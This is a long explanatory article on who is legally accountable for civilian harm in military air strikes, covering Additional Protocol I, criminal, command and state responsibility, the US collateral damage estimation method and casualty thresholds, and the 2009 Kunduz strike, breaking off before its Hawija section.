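# Human accountability for collateral-damage decisions in military targeting

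## What is decided before a strike, and whom the law holds responsible

Collateral damage is the military term for the civilian deaths, injuries and destruction that an attack on a military target causes incidentally. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, permits some of it. The law forbids attacks directed at civilians, and attacks on lawful targets when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with what the attack is likely to achieve. So before a planned air strike, someone must forecast the harm, and someone must decide whether the strike may go ahead despite it.

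Accountability for these decisions means finding those people in the official documents and establishing what they must answer for. This was already difficult before computers had much part in the work. Decision-support systems, meaning software that proposes, ranks or assesses targets or strikes for a human who decides, make it harder, since a commander may now rely on a software forecast to approve a target that software nominated. The main written rules date from 1977, before these systems, and impose their duties on people who plan attacks and decide upon them.

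### Four acts before a strike

Four acts come before a planned strike, and accounts of strikes that went wrong often fail to distinguish them. Someone confirms that the target is lawful, for example a fighter, or an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Someone produces a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian deaths and damage the strike is likely to cause. Someone makes the proportionality judgement, the legal decision whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. And an authorised person gives the sign-off, which approves the strike. The commander with the power to approve a particular strike is its target engagement authority.

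One officer can do all of this alone, and under time pressure sometimes must. In a large headquarters, intelligence analysts identify the target, trained specialists run the estimate (in US forces by a set method with several levels), a lawyer advises, and a commander weighs the harm and approves or refuses. A mistake at one step affects the later ones. If an analyst mistakes a house for part of a military compound, the estimate leaves out the family inside, and the commander relies on a figure that is too low without being able to tell that from the figure itself.

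The same casualty estimate can lead to different decisions, depending on the military advantage expected from the strike. Suppose the specialists expect a strike to kill four civilians. If the target is a depot holding the ammunition for an offensive due the next morning, most commanders would probably not call four deaths excessive. If the target is a single sentry at a checkpoint that the enemy is about to abandon, few would strike.

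In 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Université Laval gathered about twenty military, government and academic experts in Quebec to discuss proportionality, under a rule that kept the speakers anonymous. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gisel) records their observation that the estimation process "is not a proportionality assessment" but a statistical tool for one side of it. The experts divided the judgement into two steps: a commander assigns a value to the expected harm and to the expected advantage, and then compares them. Nearly all held that every civilian life weighs the same. The value of the advantage depends heavily on circumstances. Killing an enemy leader, for example, is valued for its effect on the enemy's future operations, not for what the leader deserves for past ones, and the value is lower if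 a deputy can take over the next day.

Military manuals illustrate the comparison with easy cases. Shelling a village because of one sniper is disproportionate, but hitting an oil depot vital to the enemy's supplies at the cost of a few damaged houses is not. Israel's High Court of Justice gave a more useful example in 2006, because the target stays the same. If a sniper fires from his porch, soldiers may shoot back even if they hit a civilian by accident, but they may not bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents and passers-by. Cases in between are harder. One expert at Quebec described an attack expected to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then the leader of the Islamic State group, with two junior commanders and around 15 civilians, and to damage a nearby school. This expert saw no clear answer, but most of the others thought this uncertainty was acceptable and that the law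 could leave commanders some margin.

A commander might reasonably treat a one-in-ten chance of killing thirty people differently from a near certainty of killing three, even though both average out at about three deaths. Gisel notes a suggestion that commanders should weigh the likelihood as well as the size of both the harm and the military advantage. Some armed forces use a matrix that ranks harm and advantage as low, medium or high, so that high harm for low advantage rules out a strike at once. Many of the experts found such tools very useful for supporting a commander's decision, but not for replacing it.

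The order of the acts also varies. According to the experts, US forces first take every feasible step to reduce the harm and then assess proportionality, whereas some European forces assess it early and then repeatedly. The American sequence saves effort, but some of the experts warned that a staff that has worked hard to reduce the harm may come to treat whatever remains as acceptable. All agreed that a proportionality judgement has to be the last step before an attack.

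### The rules in Additional Protocol I

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, prohibits as indiscriminate any attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2) places three duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching an attack if they can expect the harm to be excessive.

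The same paragraph requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This clause specifies no class of person and is most naturally read as covering anyone able to stop the attack. A pilot who finds a crowd where the planners expected an empty yard must reconsider the attack. The Quebec experts agreed, though they noted that many pilots today never see the target and release weapons at coordinates that someone else has programmed.

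At a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (papers published in IIHL 2021), one speaker said that the duty of "those who plan or decide" depends on authority and practical capability, so it falls on the people who are able to take the precaution in question. Some states declared on joining the Protocol that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level, but the speaker saw no reason to read the text that way. On this broader view, several people can owe duties for a single strike, each for the part that he or she controlled. For example, if an analyst plans a strike and a general decides to launch it, neither can avoid responsibility by pointing to the other's role.

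Software is not on the list. On decision-support systems, the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* takes the position that humans must make the legal determinations, that responsibility for them cannot pass to a computer program, and that relying on a single system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess the available information. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, report wide agreement that the law permits some, but not unlimited, reliance on machines. Some lawyers, however, read Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not requiring that a human perform it. This dispute matters less for a strike that a commander approves, because a human has plainly decided upon the attack.

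Several states that fight often, including the United States and Israel, are not parties to the Protocol. They are still subject to custom, the unwritten law that arises from what states do and accept as binding. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, part of the ICRC's study of customary law, concluded that state practice establishes the ban on disproportionate attacks as custom, both in wars between states and in wars involving armed groups. The finding on armed groups matters because many recent air campaigns have been against them.

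The United States accepts a customary duty to take feasible precautions and publishes its own reading of the rules in its Law of War Manual. In July 2023 the US Department of Defense announced a revision that requires personnel to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The revision also adds a section on the precautions needed to verify this. The American view of which harms count is narrower than some others. Under the manual, commanders weigh only immediate or direct harms, which include the deaths of hospital patients when a strike destroys the plant that powers the hospital, but not more remote consequences. Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* argued after the revision that the manual still needed changes to reflect international law better. Parties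 and non-parties both accept, though, that somebody has to verify the target and weigh the harm, and for most strikes they disagree only about marginal points of the rules.

### The reasonable commander

No formula weighs civilian lives against military advantage, so the law needs a standard for telling defensible judgements from indefensible ones. In 2000 a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed using the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". It conceded that commanders with different training, combat experience and national histories would disagree in close cases, but thought many would agree when the harm was clearly disproportionate.

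The tribunal's judges stated the test more fully in 2003, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have foreseen excessive harm to civilians. A commander who sincerely thought the harm acceptable therefore fails the test if no reasonable person with the same information could have thought so.

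The experts at Quebec disagreed about how objective this standard is. One considered it inherently subjective, even though it requires the commander to be honest and rational. Another replied that the law cannot possibly prescribe a subjective evaluation and that no army trains its officers to make one. A further objection was that the phrase came from criminal law, which deals with individual guilt, and that it blurs a rule that binds whole armed forces. The experts also mentioned research finding that people with military expertise can react in radically different ways to similar scenarios, and some of the experts had seen different armed forces do the same. The standard therefore works best in extreme cases. Flattening a village would violate it, and striking an ammunition dump with one farmer ploughing beside it would not, but there is a wide range of decisions in between that a court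 would probably not disturb.

Commanders are judged on what was known at the time, partly because of the rule's wording. It refers to harm that is "expected" and advantage that is "anticipated", both of which lie in the future when the commander decides. On ratifying the Protocol, Australia, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and several other states declared that commanders necessarily decide on their assessment of the information available to them at the relevant time. Fairness is another reason, since nobody can act on facts that emerge only after the strike. A strike may therefore have been lawful even if it killed fifty people, or unlawful even if by luck it killed nobody.

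It does not let commanders benefit from ignorance, however. The declarations refer to information from all sources, and the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to call for more information even when their doubt is slight. Gillard (2018), in a Chatham House paper on proportionality, likewise includes harm that was reasonably foreseeable, even if the commander failed to foresee it. Past strikes also count as information. One of the Quebec experts observed that if damage assessments keep showing more harm than the estimates had forecast, later expectations have to change. A commander whose estimates have been too low for months can hardly keep relying on them without adjustment.

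### Three routes to responsibility

The law can hold a person or state responsible for an unlawful strike in three ways: individual criminal liability, command responsibility and state responsibility. These differ most in the fault each requires.

Individual criminal liability is the narrowest form of legal responsibility. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes a disproportionate attack a war crime, but its wording differs from the Protocol's.

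| | Additional Protocol I, Article 51(5)(b) | Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State of mind | The harm "may be expected" | The person launches the attack intentionally and "in the knowledge" that it will cause the harm |
| Degree of harm | "excessive" | "clearly excessive" |
| Compared with | "concrete and direct military advantage" | "concrete and direct overall military advantage" |

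Each of these changes favours the accused. The statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events, so carelessness is not enough for a conviction. The word "clearly" excludes close cases, and "overall" allows the defence to count advantages remote in time or place from the object attacked. The Quebec experts agreed that the "clearly excessive" standard applies only in criminal law, and that an acquittal under it should not narrow the rule that binds armed forces.

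A commander who makes an honest mistake is usually not liable by this route, because the required knowledge is missing. If staff report that a house is empty and the commander approves a strike that kills twelve people inside, the commander did not know that the attack would kill them. The separate crime of directing an attack against civilians requires the intent to attack civilians, so it does not cover a commander who mistakes a family for a group of fighters. A commander who expected the twelve deaths and thought them justified did know of the harm, and the argument is then over whether it was clearly excessive. A prosecutor has a possible case only against this last kind of commander, or where there is evidence that the supposed mistake was not honest.

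The International Criminal Court's prosecutor considered the Israeli boarding of a vessel bound for Gaza, in which ten civilians died, and judged that it was not disproportionate. The prosecutor reasoned that the Israeli forces probably regarded seizing the vessel as essential to their blockade and expected low-level violence and some casualties, but not ten deaths.

Prosecution faces other limits. The Rome Statute makes disproportionate attack a crime only in international armed conflicts, not in wars between a state and an armed group. The United States and Israel have not joined the court, although it can try their nationals for crimes on a member's territory. There are also few precedents, and the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a reference work from Médecins Sans Frontières, calls the case law on targeting "scarce and sketchy". The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted in some cases, but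 its appeal judges twice found that a trial chamber had condemned shelling as disproportionate without properly establishing the military advantage. This was among the criticisms in the judgment that overturned the convictions in the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. In the case of Jadranko Prlić and others, the appeal judges called it a legal error, though not one that invalidated the finding of an unlawful attack on civilians. Courts can count the dead from outside evidence, but they depend largely on the attacker's own files to establish what the commander hoped to gain.

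Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Despite its broad name, it does not cover a commander's liability for personally ordering a criminal strike, which falls under the ordinary rules on ordering a crime. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if forces under his or her effective control commit a crime because he or she failed to control them properly. Liability also requires that the commander knew of the crime or, in the circumstances at the time, should have known, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, repress it or refer it to the authorities for investigation.

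The "should have known" standard in Article 28 is a lower bar than knowledge, but it mostly does not catch the careless commander who escapes Article 8. The superior is liable only if subordinates committed a crime, and if they all made honest mistakes there may be none. Article 28 has more force when unlawful strikes recur and reports of them reach a headquarters that does nothing.

State responsibility does not depend on anybody's guilt, so a strike can be a breach by the state without being a crime by anyone. The rules on conduct in war bind the parties to a conflict, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and a breach can oblige it to pay compensation. The Quebec experts gave the example of a commander too junior or poorly trained for the decision, whose inexperience might affect his or her criminal liability but would not necessarily reduce the responsibility of the party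 that put the commander in that position. States must also suppress all violations, not only crimes, for instance through administrative investigations. Arai-Takahashi, in *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity*, aptly describes the question of excessive casualties as lying at an awkward crossroads between state responsibility and individual criminal liability.

State responsibility still requires a breach, and civilian deaths alone do not prove one. If the attacker took all feasible precautions and had no reason to expect excessive harm, the strike was lawful on the usual view, whatever harm followed. An honest and reasonable mistake therefore generally creates no responsibility under any of the three routes. An honest but careless mistake can put the state in breach without leading to anyone's conviction under international law, though national military codes often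 allow punishment for neglect of duty. This gap in the law exists even when no computer is involved, and it is separate from the "responsibility gap" that some writers fear when a machine contributes to harm and no person can fairly answer for it.

The physical damage from a strike shows very little about whether a mistake was honest or reasonable, because that depends on what information the people who made the decision had at the time. The evidence is in the strike record, meaning everything kept about one strike decision, including the estimate, approvals, messages and video. Gisel reports that technologically advanced armed forces usually document their targeting decisions, but the experts at Quebec disagreed over whether states should publish such records even after a war. Some thought publication would show how seriously a state had applied the law, while others feared that future enemies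 would learn how to exploit it. The legal questions about any strike are therefore hard to answer without first establishing who approved it and what the record shows.

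## How the United States estimates collateral damage and who approves the strike

US forces forecast civilian harm with a standard method set out in Instruction 3160.01 from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The Pentagon released an earlier edition, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), under the Freedom of Information Act. Its replacement, 3160.01C, is classified and may differ in some details.

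Commanders weigh the collateral damage estimate against the military advantage when they judge proportionality. They are told that the figures are not "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data", and that other considerations, such as the objective or the danger to friendly troops, may outweigh them. Following the method neither adds to a commander's duties under the law of war nor reduces them. The estimate also helps determine how far up the chain of command a strike must go for approval, and this second use matters more for accountability.

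### Five questions and five levels

Someone has to answer five questions before a strike. Has anyone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many casualties will the attack probably cause? Would that harm be excessive, and does the decision have to go to a higher commander? The last question combines two separate issues, because whether a strike is lawful doesn't depend on whether a local commander can approve it or the president must.

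Analysts work through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target, using a radius from official tables, and check whether any civilian object is inside it. If none is, they call the estimate "low" and stop. Otherwise they go to the next level, where they use more information about the weapon and the buildings and place more restrictions on the attack, which usually shrinks the area.

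| Level | What the analyst examines | What a low result allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Initial analysis | The target's identity, function and surroundings, with one radius wide enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon | A strike without restrictions from the method |
| 2. General analysis | The surroundings, with a radius for guided weapons | A strike with guided weapons |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | The surroundings, with a radius for one particular weapon | A strike with that weapon |
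| 4. Refined analysis | The construction of nearby buildings | A strike with that weapon, under tighter conditions |
| 5. Casualty analysis | The number of people likely to become casualties | A strike on the local commander's authority, sometimes only at certain hours |

A low result can still leave some risk. At the first three levels, it means that an unprotected person standing outside the hazard area has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound.

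Only at level 5 do analysts estimate a number of casualties, and only there can the final result be "high". Some targets go to this level automatically. They include "dual-use" sites, such as power stations that serve both an army and a city, and places where the enemy has forced or tricked civilians into acting as human shields. For each affected building, the analyst multiplies length by width by number of floors, estimates what share of the building the hazard area covers, and applies a formula:

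estimated casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25, depending mainly on how close the people are to the explosion and whether they are indoors. The analyst makes separate estimates for day, night and special occasions such as religious holidays. For each, the analyst adds up the figures for all the buildings, adds any human shields and rounds up. "Casualties" include the injured, although people discussing these figures often mention only deaths.

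The population densities come from tables that list types of building, from village houses to hospitals and stadiums. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the tables. Each regional combatant command, the headquarters that runs US operations in one part of the world, is responsible for the tables for its region. The published edition contains only a blank form, so outsiders cannot check the numbers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intended the numbers to be cautious and based them on the highest normal occupancy for each activity, but they depend on the available data. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for Iraq in 2003, told Defense Daily in 2021 that he and his colleagues had used historical census figures, which he was sure were very old.

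Commands may replace the table's figure with their own if they have watched a site long enough to know its "pattern of life", the routines of the people there. Their figure remains valid only while they keep that information current. Imagery behind an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the joint force commander grants a waiver because nothing suggests that the area has changed. A city's population can change considerably within 90 days if residents are fleeing or refugees are arriving.

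### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list several exclusions from the collateral damage estimate. The method assumes that weapons work as designed, so it ignores malfunctions. It omits secondary explosions, such as those from stored ammunition or fuel that a bomb sets off, because nobody can predict them consistently. It also omits people whose presence the analyst cannot reasonably predict, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars. Tank guns, aircraft cannon and some rockets need no formal estimate, on the reasoning that the danger from them depends on where the rounds scatter. The legal rules still cover all of these harms and weapons if the attacker can foresee the result.

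The worksheet covers the civilian buildings around a target, but it covers the target's own occupants only if the site is dual-use or intelligence indicates that human shields are inside. If analysts mistake a family's house for a command post, the calculation therefore leaves out the family. Most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, according to a footnote in the instruction. The estimator is not primarily responsible for identifying the target, but must confirm that someone has done so and then bases the estimate on that identification.

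A strike can kill far more civilians than its approver expected, as happened in west Mosul on 17 March 2017. US forces dropped a single guided bomb on a building in the al-Jadidah district where two Islamic State snipers were on the second floor. According to the Pentagon's investigation, as reported by Defense Daily, the bomb killed the snipers but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The target engagement authority, John Richardson, then a brigadier general based in Erbil, did not know that the civilians were there. The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that Richardson would not have approved the strike if he had known.

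The method excludes explosives of this kind but not the number of people in the building. Accounts conflict over whether the information available before the strike pointed to a high risk for civilians. The question of what Richardson and his staff could have found out therefore concerns the number of occupants more than the secondary explosion.

### Who advises and who approves

Estimators do not approve strikes. They must pass an accredited course and then show their unit that they can make accurate estimates under supervision. They must recertify if they go a year without making an estimate. When they brief a commander, they must explain their assumptions and the uncertainties in any measures to reduce the harm.

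The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine for operations that combine several services, treats intelligence agencies as advisers too. A joint force commander, who leads such an operation, may choose to ask them to check that a proposed target is what it appears to be, but an unfavourable answer does not restrict the commander's authority. The check is meant to clarify the risk, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". An agency that wrongly describes a building may have caused the mistake, but under this doctrine the commander is still responsible for the decision.

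The joint force commander also approves a prioritised list of targets. Approving the list does not authorise any particular strike, since a listed target may never be attacked. To find out who approved a strike that killed civilians, an investigator has to identify the target engagement authority for that attack.

Military lawyers advise on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and how forces may attack. They have no formal authority to approve or refuse a strike, but their objection may stop one. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who headed the Predator drone operations cell in 2001, described such a case to Defense Daily. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. Gersten says that Lieutenant General Chuck Wald tried to order a strike before Omar drove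 away, but that a lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida told him he could not, because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were not civilians.

This is one participant's recollection twenty years later, and Gersten clearly thought the lawyer was wrong. If it is accurate, the lawyer in effect made the decision. A lawyer can also influence a decision to strike, when a hesitant commander goes ahead because the lawyer has not objected. The commander is still the approver in that case, but an account that mentions only the commander omits the lawyer's influence.

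When a strike needed approval from above the local commander, the rules for the operation determined who could give it. Defense Daily describes appeals to the head of the air operations centre, the combatant commander, the defence secretary or even the president. Under the 2015 instruction, any "high" estimate at level 5 went by default to the secretary or the president through the sensitive target approval and review procedure. Orders could delegate this authority, which would explain why officers below the secretary often gave the approval.

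A target can also be sensitive for other reasons, such as the risk of a political crisis or damage across a border, so the local commander may not have the authority to approve a strike even when the casualty estimate is low.

### Planned, urgent and self-defence strikes

This sequence of estimate, advice and approval works best when there is enough time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish "deliberate" targeting, for targets that planners know about in advance, from "dynamic" targeting, for those that emerge during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. In principle, the same standards apply to both, but staff may know much less about a dynamic target at the time of the strike.

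For urgent strikes, a combatant commander may authorise a field estimate, which a controller on the ground, an artillery observer or the aircrew makes, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that can increase risk. They ask commanders to ensure that at least one person in the approval chain is a certified estimator and that somebody documents the estimate for later review. A formal estimate produces a worksheet, but anyone reviewing a spoken estimate depends on someone having written it down or kept a recording.

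An urgent target can still need higher approval. The 2018 doctrine gives the example of a ballistic missile site that poses an immediate threat but whose collateral damage estimate exceeds the limit in the rules of engagement. Such a target is both "time-sensitive" and "sensitive", the doctrine's word for a target that the defence secretary or the president must review and approve. Under the 2015 instruction, however, commanders should not use the estimation method as the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target.

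Commanders have the most freedom when they act in self-defence. The method does not limit their right of self-defence, including when troops on the ground are in a fight, although they should use no more force than a decisive response requires. A strike in self-defence can therefore go ahead without a formal estimate or a referral upwards, since soldiers under fire cannot wait for either. But describing a strike as self-defence also means that fewer people must approve it and that it leaves less paperwork, so an investigator has to check that description as carefully as an estimate.

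### The casualty threshold

For about a decade and a half, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value was the main link between the collateral damage estimate and the person who approved the strike. Adams (2017) describes it as the maximum number of possible civilian casualties, per strike, within a decision-maker's authority. A local commander could not approve a strike above the cut-off alone, even if the strike was lawful. A strike below the cut-off could still be disproportionate, for instance if the target had almost no military value.

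The defence secretary or the president set the threshold in the rules of engagement for an operation, and if neither had, the combatant commander could. Whoever set it decided in advance which strikes would reach senior officials.

Gersten traces the idea of a threshold to the failure to kill Mullah Omar. He told Defense Daily that some months later Central Command held a conference to agree on figures that commanders could cite against lawyers and other "second guessers". With a limit of six, a commander who saw four possible civilians near a target could proceed without an argument. By his account, the threshold began as a way to protect commanders' discretion, although its later defenders valued it as a restraint.

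The limit varied by theatre, period and target. It was 30 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. For much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. Gersten said the limit was typically zero for a low-level commander but would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. Israel has also set casualty limits in advance during its war in Gaza.

Under a zero limit, officers could still carry out strikes that might harm civilians, but they had to request authority first. During the campaign against Islamic State, Gersten was a deputy commander of the coalition's task force, and he recalls waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request authority for a strike with a limit of 15. Austin's answer, "100 times out of 100", was that Gersten should do what he thought best. It is hard to say who made the proportionality judgement in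 these cases, because Austin granted the authority but, by Gersten's account, left the judgement to him. A record that showed only "approved by Central Command" would suggest a second review that may never have taken place.

Supporters thought the threshold was worth keeping anyway. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that it forced commanders to discuss what civilian harm was acceptable. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less harm. But the effect is difficult to isolate because the rules loosened during the battle for Mosul, and fighting in a crowded city would have raised deaths regardless.

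David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, objected that the zero limit was far stricter than the law and prolonged the war, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. His objection applies to a very low limit but not to one of, say, ten. Garlasco's criticism applies to any limit. He argued that commanders cannot trust the forecast they compare with the limit if nobody checks forecasts against the actual deaths.

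Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that the department had stopped using the values in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine because it found them neither effective nor useful. The classified edition of Instruction 3160.01 reflects this change. When the article appeared in June 2021, it was unclear whether the department would bring back the values or adopt a non-numerical alternative.

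The Pentagon says its standard method no longer contains a casualty threshold, but combatant commands must still refer some strikes upwards. Under the 2018 doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, targets go to the defence secretary or the president if their expected collateral damage exceeds the theatre's criteria for sensitive targets. No "mechanistic or numeric process" may settle the decision alone. The public documents do not make clear whether the orders for a particular operation express any of these criteria as a number.

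### How an assumption about occupants changes the approver

This example uses invented numbers and the rules of the 2015 instruction. A commander wants to bomb a militia's communications post, and the casualty threshold for the operation is five. Next to the post is a two-storey apartment block, 50 feet long and 40 feet wide, with 4,000 square feet of floor space. The hazard area covers half the building, and the casualty factor is 1.0. The same number of people are home by day and by night, and there is no holiday or other special event.

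Two analysts disagree about how many people live there. The first uses the standard density for the region. The second assumes four more residents because of reports that displaced families are moving in with relatives.

| Invented example | First analyst | Second analyst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People per 1,000 square feet | 2 | 3 |
| People in the whole block | 8 | 12 |
| Affected floor area | 2,000 square feet | 2,000 square feet |
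| Estimated casualties | 2 × 2 × 1.0 = 4 | 2 × 3 × 1.0 = 6 |
| Result with a threshold of 5 | Level 5, low | Level 5, high |
| Who must approve | The local commander | The defence secretary or the president, unless orders delegate the authority |

Both analysts assess the same target, weapon and building, and neither makes an arithmetic error. Their estimates differ by four residents, whom nobody has counted individually, and that difference determines whether the strike is decided in the field or in Washington.

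If the second analyst learns that four of the twelve residents go out to work during the day, the estimate stays at six at night but falls to four by day. The instruction requires only one period to be at or below the threshold, so the result becomes "low" with the restriction "day attack only", and the local commander can approve the strike again. The estimate would also fall if the block were only in the outer half of the hazard radius, because the casualty factor would drop to 0.25 and the night-time estimate would be two. Where nearby buildings differ in strength, the Joint Chiefs of Staff let analysts choose between techniques and acknowledge that one may produce a higher casualty figure than another. Analysts must then be consistent and state their assumptions.

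Whoever supplies the number of occupants therefore helps determine who must approve the strike. The number may come from the laboratory that compiled the density table, a drone crew that watched the street, a ground commander who says the block is half empty, or software. The Pentagon uses a program called the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine to automate parts of the collateral damage estimate. Any program that fills in the number of occupants affects approval just as an analyst who enters it would.

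This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Local observation is often better than a regional average, and the instruction rightly gives it priority. But the standard densities are deliberately high, so observation will probably lower the estimate more often than raise it, and the command that does the observing is often the one that wants to strike. An estimate that is too low also removes a safeguard. If the true figure is six and the analyst reports four, the strike never reaches the senior official who might have questioned the assumption. An estimate that is too high delays the decision, but it brings in another reviewer.

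Comparing forecasts with results would show whether the inputs were consistently too low. Howard told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to produce statistics on how well a particular estimating tool reduces civilian casualties, because so many other factors affect them. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, saying that predicted and actual outcomes differed enough to make such statistics necessary. Lewis has the stronger argument, because the department can check whether buildings it recorded as holding eight people usually held twelve without isolating the effect of one tool. Garlasco said that US forces had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015.

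### What the record contains and whom it names

The documents for a planned strike are in several places. Staff keep the intelligence, planning and legal information about a target in an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages in a central repository. The folder should also include the estimator's assumptions. If pattern-of-life data changed the estimate, the analyst must note this on the annotated image of the target and in the Modernized Integrated Database, the national store of general military intelligence. That database is also the system of record for protected sites such as hospitals and schools.

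These entries describe the target and the calculation in detail, but they are much less informative about people.

| Record | Contents | Whom it identifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target folder | Intelligence, operational, planning and legal information, and the estimator's assumptions | Filed by a code for the target; the published rules do not make the approver's name a standard entry |
| Casualty worksheet | Size and function of each building, density, casualty factor, estimate | No column for a name |
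| Final estimate | Level, low or high, restrictions, number of casualties | No field for a name |
| Register of estimators | Name, rank, training date, score, trainer | The estimator, but not the strikes that he or she worked on |
| Higher approval | Decision by the defence secretary, the president or a delegate | The office is clear from the rules; the procedure is secret |
| Operations log | Times, orders and reports during the strike | Normally duty positions or call signs |

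*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's earlier edition of the instruction, required the staff to keep this register, with these personal details, in a central database. The 2015 edition kept a similar registry. Oddly, the published rules are most exact about names when they cover who passed a course. Units may well record an approver's name in a message, a log or a signed form, so the rules do not show that approvers go unrecorded. But an investigator who has only the worksheet and the final estimate will know how many casualties the staff expected and will have to look elsewhere for the name of the person who accepted them.

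Much of the rest is not public. In a list of their directives, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) marked the instruction on sensitive target approval as secret and restricted, and the standing rules of engagement as secret. The public can therefore read how an analyst arrives at an estimate of "high", but not the full procedure by which a senior official then approves or rejects the strike. Records of individual strikes usually become public only if the military releases them or someone leaks them. In the Mosul case, outsiders can identify Richardson as the target engagement authority because in 2020, three years after the strike, Central Command released documents from its investigation.

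## Kunduz 2009 and Hawija 2015: one commander, then a coalition

Colonel Georg Klein of the German army ordered an air strike near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, on 4 September 2009. Unlike at Mosul, nobody had to wait for released files to learn who had approved the strike, and recordings of the radio traffic captured how he ordered it. Yet no court convicted him or made Germany compensate the victims.

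Six years later, a series of officers and committees approved a Dutch attack on an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. They expected it to kill no civilians, but it killed at least 70. AI had no part in either strike.

### Two fuel tankers on a sandbank

Klein commanded the German base at Kunduz, part of ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. On the evening of 3 September, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which then got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz river, a few kilometres from the base. Klein feared that the fighters would use the tankers as bombs against his troops.

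A US bomber found the tankers around midnight but had to leave to refuel. The Germans declared "troops in contact" to get more aircraft, meaning ground forces were in a fight, although no ISAF soldiers were near the river. Two American F-15s arrived. The declaration probably also let Klein act with less review from above.

Klein followed events from a command post at the base. The aircraft sent infrared video that showed people as small spots around the tankers, and nobody could tell fighters from villagers on it. Many villagers had come to collect fuel. Klein depended on a single Afghan informant to identify the people there, and his staff reached the informant by telephone through an intermediary. The informant repeatedly said that only insurgents were present.

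The F-15 crews were less sure. They asked whether the people on the ground posed an imminent threat, and the German air controller, speaking for Klein, said they did. The crews offered more than once to fly low over the river first, a "show of force" that would have given people a chance to run. Klein turned this down. Shortly before 2 a.m. the aircraft dropped two 500-pound guided bombs.

Nobody has established how many people died. NATO's investigators gave a range of 17 to 142. An Afghan government commission counted 99 dead, of whom it considered 69 Taliban and 30 civilians. Germany later made payments for 91 dead and 11 seriously injured, without admitting liability. Just Security's *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights* puts the number of civilians killed or injured at around a hundred.

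### Why Klein was not convicted

Germany's Federal Prosecutor General opened a formal investigation of Klein and his air controller in March 2010 and closed it a month later. The German code of international crimes, like the Rome Statute, punishes a disproportionate attack only if the attacker expects the excessive civilian harm. Prosecutors concluded that Klein believed everyone at the river was an insurgent, so he expected no civilian deaths. They also rejected a charge under ordinary homicide law because they considered the attack lawful under the law of war, given the information he had.

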